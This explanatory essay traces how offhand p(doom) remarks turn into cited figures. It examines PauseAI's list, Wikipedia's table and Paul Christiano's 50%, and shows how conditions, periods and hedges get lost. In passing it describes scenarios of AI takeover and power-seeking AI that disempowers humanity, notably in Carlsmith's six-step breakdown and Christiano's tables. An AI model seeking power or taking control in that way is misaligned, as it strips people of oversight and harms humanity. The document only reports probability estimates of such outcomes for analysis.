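# How offhand remarks become cited p(doom) figures

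## What a p(doom) figure is and how a remark becomes a citation

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. In probability theory, P(X) is the probability of X, but "doom" has no agreed definition. Some speakers mean human extinction, while others mean a loss of human control. Many of the figures now circulating began as remarks. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", Legg wrote, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His entry in a public table of p(doom) figures now reads "c. 5–50%".

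Readers tend to take a p(doom) figure for a credence, the degree of belief a person has in a claim, expressed as a probability. The usual way to determine a credence is through betting. If you would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is about 30%. This method fails for doom. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a note on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a bet on the apocalypse is worth nothing, however likely the apocalypse may be, because nobody would be around to collect. Scoring forecasters on their results has a similar problem, since someone who always answers 0% will score well for as long as anyone is alive to check.

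The note addresses this problem with a thought experiment. A genie offers to replace the world's actual future with one spin of a wheel, which dooms the world with probability p and saves it otherwise. Almost everyone refuses to spin at 99%, and a person who is worried about AI accepts at 1%. That person's p(doom) is the value of p in between at which their answer changes. Someone whose p(doom) is 50% would spin at 49% and decline at 51%.

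This works, but the wheel has only two outcomes, so the flipping point equals the person's credence only if "saved" is about as good as the futures they expect without doom. Someone who expects a rather miserable future even without doom would spin at a somewhat higher p. "Doomed" also needs a definite meaning, and people define it differently. According to the note, Elon Musk counts a permanent loss of human control without extinction as a good outcome.

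A p(doom) can mean something precise, but a podcast guest may not have done this kind of thinking before answering. An offhand estimate is a number that someone gives without preparation, usually without a defined event or date. A considered estimate is a number that someone gives for a defined event, period and condition after working through the reasons. The two look the same in print, and the setting alone does not show which kind a number is (Legg was answering by email, not on air). A considered estimate can still be a bad one.

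### What a usable figure has to fix

To be usable, a p(doom) figure has to specify the event, the period, the condition, and whether the speaker has taken other people's views into account.

The most troublesome part of a p(doom) figure is deciding which events count as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population, but humanity can eventually recover; the chapter's historical examples include the Black Death. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. This includes extinction, a takeover in which AI systems permanently disempower the people who survive, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Under these definitions, an AI-designed plague that killed a billion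 people would not be existential if civilisation recovered, though plenty of people would still call it doom.

Journalists also differ on what counts as doom. In the Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, it means a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) killing all humans in the coming decades. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) writes that it can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, depending on who is talking.

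A reader commenting on King's LessWrong essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) made up an exchange that shows the damage this can do. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, and Bob says his is 5%. Both think AI will very probably disempower humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and Bob counts only extinction, so their figures differ by 85 points even though they expect the same things to happen. They do disagree about whether the benefits of AI would justify disempowerment, but the two figures don't show that. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people drop the umbrella term in most cases and talk directly about extinction, takeover or whatever outcome they have in mind.

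King's list of possible meanings of "p(doom)" ranges from AI killing us within 5 to 10 years to AI killing us within 80 to 200 years. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. A person's figure for the indefinite future must be at least as high as their figure for a fixed period.

Conditions are easier to miss, because a speaker can have one in mind without saying so. A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else happens first. Two of King's readings are conditional. One is the probability that we die shortly after AGI arrives, given that someone builds it, and the other is the same probability given superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that matches people at more or less every kind of mental work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on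 *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed that people split the figure into "p(doom | agi)" and "p(agi)", where the bar means "given".

A p(doom) figure may or may not take other people's opinions into account. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reading of the evidence alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to what others think. A researcher who finds the arguments for doom convincing, but whose equally able colleagues mostly don't, may hold two quite different numbers in good faith.

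Some invented figures show how far apart one person's honest answers can lie. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 40% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe if so. Suppose too that she expects any such catastrophe to follow quickly, and sees no real danger from AI short of superintelligence. Then

P(doom by 2100) = P(superintelligence by 2100) × P(doom | superintelligence by 2100) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

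She also thinks there is a one in eight chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035, with the same 40% danger if it does, which gives 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05, or 5%. Half of the catastrophes she imagines leave survivors. A colleague whose judgement she trusts as much as her own puts the figure for 2100 at 4%.

| What the interviewer asks her | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If superintelligence arrives this century, will it cause an existential catastrophe? | 40% |
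| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% |
| The same, giving your colleague's view equal weight with your own? | 12% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 10% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2035? | 5% |

The highest of her five answers is eight times the lowest, though she has not changed her mind or been vague. An interviewer who asks only for her p(doom) might hear any of them.

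Two researchers can also appear to agree when they don't. Suppose one puts the chance of doom by 2100 at 20%, and a second also says 20% but means the chance given superintelligence. If the second puts the chance of superintelligence this century at one in ten, his figure for 2100 is 2%, but a table would list both researchers at 20%.

### Where the term came from

The term p(doom) seems to have first appeared on 25 May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, commented on a LessWrong post and wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He was writing about the end of the world in general, not about AI. One of his explanations was attention-seeking, and he observed that the astronomer Martin Rees got attention when he mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

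For more than a decade, p(doom) was shorthand among AI researchers and the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong whose members like to state their beliefs as explicit probabilities. The term spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI, and reporters picked up the term along with the warnings. On 6 December, Kevin Roose wrote a New York Times article about it, headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

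King published his essay less than a month later. Besides the ambiguity, he complained that many people had started to use a high p(doom) as an in-group signal or a way to open a conversation. He labelled the essay complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so this is only an insider's impression. The wider audience also made the figures harder to interpret, because newspaper readers have only the details the reporter kept and can't ask what a number refers to, as someone who hears it over dinner can.

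### From remark to citation

A quote chain is the series of sources, each citing the one before, that leads from the original words to a later citation. A p(doom) figure usually starts as a hedged answer to a question, then appears in a clip or transcript, a headline, a row in a public table, and finally a citation in an article, paper or slide deck, though many chains skip one or two of these steps.

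Elicitation is how an interviewer or a survey obtains a probability from someone, including the wording of the question, the setting and what the person heard first. A careful question specifies the event, the period and the condition, so the person answering has no reason to repeat them, and anyone who later quotes only the answer leaves them out. An interviewer who just asks "What's your p(doom)?" hasn't specified any of the three.

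Another answer in Legg's 2011 interview was later cited without its conditions. Alexander Kruel, whose interviews from 2011 to 2013 are collected on LessWrong as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, asked Legg by what year he would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. An explanatory remark also ruled out wars and assumed favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. A TIME profile of Legg reports his estimate from the interview as a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, without mentioning these conditions. The profile has the number and the year right, but a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that one of the conditions would fail before 2028 would have to lower the 50% to about 40%.

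The answer usually comes with hedges, such as "maybe" or "off the top of my head". Some information is already lost, because the speaker has turned a vague feeling into a round number, and "10%" may stand for a calculation or for "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The hedges are often in the sentences before and after the number, so someone making a clip is likely to cut them first. A transcript keeps every word but loses the tone, so a joking or offhand answer reads as a serious one.

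A headline has room for little more than a name, a number and a verb. To save space, an editor can give only the more alarming end of a range, change "something goes badly wrong" to "AI destroys humanity", or leave out a condition.

A row, one person's entry in a public table of p(doom) figures, has even less room, with only a name, a value, and perhaps a date and a short note. Whoever fills it in has to turn a sentence into a value. Legg's two maybes became the ends of a range, which is dated 2025, fourteen years after he wrote them. A table also lists the figures in one column, which makes it easy for readers to compare them even though the original questions may not be comparable.

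Citations follow, often several steps removed from the speaker. Scribner's explainer, published in September 2026, is more careful than most. It says that definitions of doom vary and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. But it gives Musk's figure as around 20% and that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as 10% to 25%, with no date or period for either. For these estimates, it links to a LinkedIn post about an earlier Axios column. For the general point that the odds depend on whom you ask, it links to a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group. A reader would have to trace the figure back through several more sources to find out what Musk was asked.

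Losing the condition or the period is more serious than losing the "maybe", which only makes the reader trust the figure too much. Without its condition or period, the figure is read as the probability of something else. For the invented researcher, the reported figure would be off by a factor of two if someone left the "if" out of her 40%, and by a factor of four if someone reported her 20% as a forecast for 2035.

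Sociologists of science described a similar process long before people quoted p(doom). In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) drew on two years that Latour spent observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute. They sorted the statements there into five types, from open conjecture to knowledge so familiar that nobody bothers to state it. The types differ largely in their "modalities", the phrases around a claim that show where it came from or how far to trust it. Writing "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X", they note, is different from writing that the structure is X. In their account, scientists work hard to get colleagues to drop the modalities and borrow the bare claim. Of 62 later citations of one of the laboratory's papers, 31 borrowed its conclusion as a fact, and a single paper raised doubts about part of the method. They also warn against reading too much into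 grammar, since a reference can weaken a claim, by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or strengthen one that would otherwise look unsupported. Their larger thesis, that scientists construct facts, has drawn philosophical criticism (*Latour's Prosaic Science* puts Latour among the "anti-realists"), but the observation about wording doesn't depend on it. The comparison with p(doom) is limited, though. A laboratory claim could lose its qualifications because other groups had repeated the work and got the same result, whereas a p(doom) figure can lose its "maybe" without anyone checking it.

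## The PauseAI list and the Wikipedia table

Anyone who looks up a person's p(doom) will probably land on either PauseAI's list or the table in Wikipedia's article on the term. Neither page gives a rule for who belongs on it or how firm a statement has to be to be included.

### PauseAI's ranking

PauseAI advocates a global moratorium on AI development, according to the EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page. It runs its website from files that anyone can see and copy. Under PauseAI's instructions for contributors, outsiders can propose an entry by editing a copy of a page and submitting the changes. The site publishes the changes automatically once someone authorized by the group accepts them. PauseAI later added a web form for editing, but people without permission to publish still have to work on a copy.

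In May 2026, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* had 31 entries, ranked from highest to lowest. Twenty-two were individuals, four were groups of survey respondents, and five were physical dangers ranked alongside them: ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, one trigger pull of Russian roulette, BASE jumping every week for a year, and a shark attack. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy was first. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, was last among the people, just above the shark attack. Each percentage linked to a source.

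The roulette entries make the ranking vivid, but unlike the p(doom) figures, they can be calculated. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of dying is 1/6, or about 17%, for one pull, and 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%, for ten. Amodei's figure, which is listed directly above the single pull, can't be worked out this way.

The time periods don't match either. PauseAI labels the shark attack risk as yearly, and the BASE jumping risk also covers one year, but PauseAI warns that the people on the list often give no time horizon and don't all define doom the same way. A danger with a 1% chance of killing you each year has about a 53% chance of killing you over 75 years, so it could rank near the bottom of such a list or much higher, depending on the period used.

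Some of the survey entries include more information. The one for AI safety researchers is a mean from 44 people in 2021, and the one for "AI engineer" has a warning that the survey's methodology may be flawed. The entry for superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) has a note on the domain experts in the same study, who put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%. That fourfold difference is a good reason to specify the event for everyone else on the list.

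PauseAI used to explain more often what its figures measured. In an older preview build of the site, PauseAI noted that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, referred specifically to AI takeover. It described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI went unregulated, and noted beside Christiano's that cumulative risk rises to 50% with human-level AI. By November 2024, PauseAI had dropped all three notes. Hinton's entry had a new note about a later remark, so the old wording may no longer have fit. PauseAI did not replace the notes for Buterin and Christiano, and Christiano's entry moved well up the ranking.

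The page also became more of a campaign tool. The older build ended with a link to an app for thinking through how probable various AI outcomes are. The November 2024 build ended with an appeal to join PauseAI, arguing that however high your p(doom) is, you probably don't want AI companies to gamble with everyone's future. Both builds listed the lowest figure first and had no references to roulette or sharks. PauseAI has since reversed the order, so the highest figures now come first. A campaign group may present its case as it likes, and the warning about definitions has stayed at the top throughout, but readers should know that the list is there to support a campaign.

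The list has no dates, so a job title is sometimes the only clue to an entry's age. In May 2026 it still listed Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, and Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, though both had left. The outdated titles suggest that nobody had revisited those entries for a while, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

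Translation can introduce new errors. The entry for PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, notes that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", meaning that most of his hope lies in humanity stopping in time. The French version, Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, describes the remaining 60% as people who think that "we can pause", which makes one man's probability look like a poll result. The French title also describes the list as a ranking of scientists, although it includes Khan, Musk and a popular blogger.

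### The Wikipedia table, row by row

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and almost anyone can edit it. On 29 November 2026, its table of p(doom) figures had 39 rows. Their references break down as follows.

| What the row rests on | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A video, a podcast or its transcript | 15 | Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind |
| A news or magazine report | 15 | LeCun |
| Posts on X | 4 | Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI |
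| The speaker's own written text | 3 | Legg |
| A report plus the speaker's own text or post | 2 | Christiano, Yampolskiy |

Of the table's 39 rows, 24 link to the speaker's own words, which is better sourcing than its casual look suggests. Checking those links can take patience, however. The one for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opens the video about 25 minutes in, where the subject comes up, but the one for the AI researcher Connor Leahy opens a long interview at the start.

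The remaining 15 rows depend on a journalist's version of what was said, and several share a source. One Fast Company explainer from July 2023 supports six of them, including the one for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roose's New York Times article supports another two. If either writer misheard or rounded figures, more than one row could be wrong.

The date column is the weakest part of the table. Nine rows have no date at all, among them those for Musk, Khan, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. In the other thirty, the column mixes at least three kinds of date:

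- For the physicist Max Tegmark it gives the day he posted his figure.
- For Amodei it gives the day an Axios article came out.
- For the investor Marc Andreessen it gives 19 June 2024, which is the day an editor retrieved a New Yorker article from the previous March.

Legg's row also has a retrieval date, so the table dates his 2011 answer to 2025. Sorting by date puts him after Hinton's June 2024 interview, as if he had been assessing ChatGPT-era systems. The row for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has the same error, but the two-day gap there is harmless.

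Six rows cite the same Fast Company article, published on 12 July 2023, but their dates differ. The row for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has the correct date. The rows for the software engineer Grady Booch and for Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, have 7 December 2023, apparently because somebody read 12/07 with the month first. As a result, Hendrycks appears to have spoken about five months after Leike. The other three rows have no date.

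Most of the details that make a figure usable are in footnotes, because the table's "Notes" column holds job descriptions. Thirteen rows have an explanatory footnote, but only four of those footnotes give a period for the catastrophe itself. The estimate from "15", founder of the voice-generation site 15.ai, is for extinction by 2100. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gives an estimate for the next decade, and Yampolskiy gives one for the next 100 years. Christiano's estimate covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI.

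The table also puts conditions in footnotes. The 50% for Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies only if somebody creates artificial superintelligence. Mostaque's 50% has no footnote, but the two figures look identical in the column. Only Hinton's row has this kind of qualification in the cell itself, which gives both his all-things-considered estimate and his independent impression.

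Footnotes are also easy to omit. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) has a five-row table whose figures all match Wikipedia's, but the table leaves out Wikipedia's dates and notes.

The table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article changes a good deal from year to year. It had 33 rows in August 2025 and 31 in March 2026, when it still had no date column. Editors had removed four people, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud, who was back by November. The March version also listed Roko Mijic, who came up with the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, with a p(doom) of −60% to −50%. A probability can't be negative, so Mijic was presumably joking, but editors included the figure on the basis of two posts on X and had removed it by November.

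Two other corrections were more substantial, and they show that Wikipedia's system works when someone checks the cited source. Bengio's row read 50% in August 2025 and March 2026, then 20% in November. All three versions cite the same ABC News article, so the wrong number stood for at least seven months while editors could have corrected it by opening the link. Editors also changed the row for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, from 50%, based on a Spectator article, to 10–90%, based on an essay he wrote in 2022.

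### Two stricter compilations

In 2020, before either table became well known, Michael Aird built a more careful collection for the research group Convergence Analysis. His database listed every estimate he could find of existential risk or a similarly extreme outcome, from any cause.

Aird compiled his collection because people kept citing the same weak source, an informal 2008 survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk. He believed it had influenced major decisions, including his own choice of career, though other researchers had already described its estimates as probably very subjective and unreliable. He expected people to treat the philosopher Toby Ord's new figures, from his book *The Precipice*, the same way for perhaps another dozen years. When only a few numbers exist, readers anchor on them and repeat them to each other. Aird hoped a large collection would give readers many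 different anchors that would partly cancel out, and would show how much the estimates disagreed. He also thought the numbers were probably better than nothing, or than words like "plausible".

Aird also gave reasons to doubt the estimates. Nobody has data on past human extinctions. Many of the estimates were little more than quick guesses, and it was often unclear exactly what had been estimated. Experts' forecasts are often unreliable even a few years out. And the people who estimate existential risk tend to be those who already worry about it. That last point counts against his hope about anchors, because errors cancel only if they fall in different directions, and a collection drawn mostly from worried people could be biased in one direction however large it grew. His best safeguard was a blank copy of the spreadsheet, which he put first so that readers could write down their own estimates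 before seeing anyone else's. Neither PauseAI's list nor Wikipedia's table has anything similar.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's database and narrows it to AI. The page, last edited in December 2023, has 25 rows from 15 people, because one person can have several. Each row gives the year, the source and what the person was estimating. A final column shows whether the figure is the person's latest and their best guess, rather than a conditional estimate.

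The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave has three rows from a single conversation in 2019. He put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any AI safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount, and 10–20% in the best case. Anyone compiling a table with one cell per person would have had to choose among these estimates, and could have printed a figure as low as 10% or as high as 70%.

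Several people appear in both places, which makes it possible to see what the shorter format leaves out.

| Person | Wikipedia, November 2026 | AI Impacts, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10%, dated October 2023 | 10% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 (2020); 20% for humanity losing charge of its future, if something more intelligent appears this century (2020) |
| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | 85%, dated November 2024 | 80% for humanity not surviving the next 50 years (2023); over 90% without a major international regulatory effort (2023) |
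| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50%, dated October 2026 | 2% for the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction (2023) |

Ord's figure is 10% in both columns, but Wikipedia's date comes from a news article published three years after the book. Aaronson's two figures are far apart, but they cover different outcomes. His 2023 figure was for extinction, while the one on Wikipedia has the footnote "Depending on the definition of doom" and covers scenarios in which people doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Part of the difference may be a change of mind, but readers can't tell how much from the two numbers alone.

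The AI Impacts page also shows how some people reached their figures. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to make than versions that seek power in unintended ways but look attractive to deploy (40%).
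4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The inputs are still judgements, and he raised his total to more than 10% the following year. But a critic can change the probability that seems wrong and see how the total changes. Doubling the third probability, for example, doubles the total.

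The forecaster Peter Wildeford instead listed 13 ways the century might go, gave each a probability, and added up the five in which AI leads to an existential catastrophe, getting 25.2% (13 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 0.2). The 7% is for a future in which AI broadly shares human values, but people abuse animals or digital minds so badly that Wildeford counts it as an existential loss. Someone who uses "doom" to mean only human extinction would count only the 1% and the 0.2%, for a total of 1.2%. A table with one number per person wouldn't show which definition was used.

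AI Impacts' stricter columns don't guarantee reliable entries. AI Impacts calls its page an early draft that may contain errors. Wildeford's current row rests on a Slack channel and a private conversation, which outsiders can't check. Christiano's row lists 0.1 under "Probability", but he was estimating how much worse the future is in expectation because of failures to align AI, which isn't the probability of any event. AI Impacts also cautions that many of the people in the table called their numbers quick, unfinished or liable to change from day to day, and that readers should take them as glimpses of someone's thinking at the time. The page is also nearly three years old, while Wikipedia's volunteers were still adding rows in the autumn of 2026.

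### Why keep public tables at all

In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The figures had been public for years. A newcomer who had just heard one researcher's "more than 10%" could open Wikipedia and find it among dozens of others, from Andreessen's 0% to Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. That spread is useful because it makes it hard for anyone to claim that the experts agree. Aird wanted people to see such a range, since those who see only one number tend to cling to it.

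Public tables leave out a lot of context, but they often link to their sources, and those links matter even more than the spread. The date listed for Legg is wrong, but readers can follow the reference to the interview and find the real one. A newspaper article that repeats the number without a link gives them no direct way to find the source.

Links to sources cannot fix the selection of people. Fifteen of Wikipedia's rows come from videos and podcasts, and four of those come from a single show, *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, argues with guests about AI catastrophe. People who aren't invited onto shows are less likely to get a row. Bardoonii (2026), a forum user who searched 392 podcast episodes, reported figures from 10% to 99%. After a reader objected, Bardoonii agreed that this wrongly implied the range was complete, and asked for episodes with guests whose estimates were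 under 5% or who rejected the question.

Other compilers have tried to keep more of the context. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It groups people by whether they think external control of AI can be enough, and flags those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier systems. Readers can then consider whether the optimists share an argument or work for the same company. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes people directly. Wikipedia lists "10–90%" for Leike, while *AI Experts* prints the exchange from the interview, including what the interviewer said.

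## Paul Christiano's 50%

Wikipedia's table lists Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 50%. He gave that number on a podcast in April 2023 and published a detailed explanation of it within days. The newspaper article that Wikipedia cites for the figure came out after the explanation.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj (2026) in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He ran the team that worked on aligning language models, or getting them to act as people intend. By the time of the podcast, he was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded to do theoretical research on the same problem.

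### The answer on Bankless

Bankless is a podcast and newsletter that mostly covers cryptocurrency. In early 2023 its hosts became worried about AI. They first interviewed Yudkowsky, who told them it was almost certainly too late to solve alignment, and then Robin Hanson, who thought a disaster was possible but not probable. Christiano was their third guest on the subject. Bankless released *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) to members on 22 April and to everyone else on 24 April.

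The discussion of probabilities takes up about two minutes of a nearly two-hour episode, in a chapter called "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, the hosts brought up an "Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario". David Hoffman, one of the hosts, remembered the question as being about the chances of "the AI alignment doom scenario playing out".

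Christiano gave two numbers. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20%, qualified with "maybe" and "something like". His view was less extreme than that of Yudkowsky, who expects AI to transform the world extremely fast. Christiano imagined a transition of more like a year, with change that keeps accelerating. A lot of things may then feel like AI problems, he said, because they happen very shortly after people build AI. Overall, he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" in the period soon after human-level AI arrives.

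Christiano gave the 10–20% in answer to the hosts' question. His 50% was for a broader question that he raised himself, and it includes disasters in which AI never takes over, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to invent. It is conditional on human-level AI and covers roughly the period shortly afterwards, but he attached no date to it. "Doom" was his own word, not the newspapers', and he didn't define it in that answer.

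The smaller number was already in circulation. Astral Codex Ten's March 2023 blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists Christiano at 10–20%, between the median machine-learning researcher in a survey (5–10%) and the average person working on alignment (about 30%). Bankless used the same range to advertise the episode. Hoffman's newsletter item announcing it, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's answer as a 10–20% chance of misalignment leading to catastrophe and does not include the 50%.

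### "My views on 'doom'"

On 27 April, three days after the episode's general release, Christiano published "My views on 'doom'" on his blog and on LessWrong. He told a reader there that he had written the post mainly because people had misread some figures he gave on a podcast.

Christiano wrote that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and that different versions of the question have different answers. He thought two distinctions caused most of the confusion. One is between dying and having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. The other is between dying from AI and dying soon afterwards from something else, because AI and other technologies had sped up change. He then answered several versions separately.

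| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| By AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| By smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
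| Through an AI takeover | 22% |
| Through most humans dying without a takeover | 9% |
| In some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

"Powerful" here means powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano confirmed to a reader that the estimates allow for people doing their best to prevent a disaster.

The three figures in bold overlap, so nobody should add them up. The 46% divides into four outcomes that don't overlap:

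- AI takes over and most humans die (11%).
- AI takes over and most humans survive (11%).
- Most humans die without a takeover (9%).
- Humanity ruins its future in some other way (15%).

This leaves 54% for everything else. The 46% includes a 20% chance that most humans die, so most humans die in about 43% of the bad futures. If you read Christiano's 50% as the chance that AI kills us all, the nearest number in his post is the 11%, and even that is too high, because by "most" he meant more than half of humanity.

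A reader noticed that Christiano's breakdown applied the ten-year limit to the deaths but not to the takeovers. Christiano replied that he thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that turned his numbers into a flow chart, includes a warning that some of the flows between outcomes are guesses.

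Christiano wrote that the numbers were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and he did not claim to have a calibrated model that produced them. He advised readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit is doubtful. He also said that he gave different answers on different days, and might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes he had considered new evidence, but normally his belief was just imprecise. In odds, 33% is one to two and 66% is two to one, a fourfold difference.

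He also ranked the numbers by how much he knew about them. Only the 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build was really related to his job. He didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate, and "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". On the other questions, he was just a person who had thought about them a bit in passing. Those questions account for 31 of the 46 points, so most of the number that became famous comes from outside the area he claimed to know about.

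The comments under the post contain yet another 50%, so someone quoting "Christiano, 50%" from this page could easily pick up the wrong one. A reader argued that without effective intervention the chance of disaster was at least 95%. Christiano first answered that he might put takeover at 50% if there were no policy effort to avoid it. He then redefined the 50% as the chance that human-built systems take over if nobody makes any effort at all, compared with his usual 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea.

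### The headlines of 3 May

The Independent published its article on the interview early on 3 May, six days after the post. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, kept the condition in his text, where Christiano predicts a 50/50 chance of doom once AI reaches human level, but the headline omits it. Cuthbertson also left out the 10–20%, along with "overall" and "maybe". He quoted the remark about things that feel like AI problems because they happen soon after AI, but without the lower number, readers couldn't tell that this was Christiano's reason for going above 20%.

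Cuthbertson introduced the figure as a significant chance that the technology would lead to "the destruction of humanity". In the post, Christiano put the chance of most humans dying at 20%, and the chance of most humans dying in an AI takeover at 11%.

The description of Christiano as one of ChatGPT's creators is also a stretch. He left OpenAI in 2021, before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The description has some basis, though, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. In an April 2024 press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the US Department of Commerce credited him with pioneering work on this method. "Helped develop a method behind ChatGPT" would have been accurate,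 but a warning from the product's creator sounds more like a confession, and readers may give the 50% more weight because of it.

Other reporters heard the same two minutes and picked different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023), published the same day, has the takeover figure in its headline and quotes both numbers in the text. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) has 50% in the headline and 10–20% in the summary below it. TechRadar also chose 50% for its headline. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, uses only the top of the lower range. Anyone who skimmed the headlines could have concluded that Christiano's p(doom) was 10–20%, 20% or 50%, and each number has some basis in what he said.

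Bove quoted both figures but still made errors. He wrote that Christiano saw a very decent chance of calamity "in the near future", but Christiano had said "shortly after" human-level AI, without saying when that would arrive. Bove also placed the 50-50 quotation before the 10–20% one. Christiano's "overall" and "more up to" make sense after a smaller number, but in the reverse order the two estimates seem to contradict each other.

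Neither Cuthbertson nor Bove mentioned "My views on 'doom'", Christiano's clarification on LessWrong. Bove's article did quote a question-and-answer session from the same site, in which Christiano explained why he had left OpenAI.

### How Wikipedia uses the post

Wikipedia's row gives 50% and dates it 3 May 2023, the day the Independent published its article. It cites both the article and the post. The access dates are 19 June 2024 for the article and 7 October 2026 for the post, so the row may have gone more than two years without citing Christiano's explanation.

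The footnote improves on the bare number. Wikipedia's editors tie the 50% to Christiano's own phrase about humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI. They also give about 20% each for human extinction and AI takeover "as a result of building powerful AI", and note that these partly overlap. Rounding 46% to 50% is fair, since the two are indistinguishable at a precision of half a significant figure.

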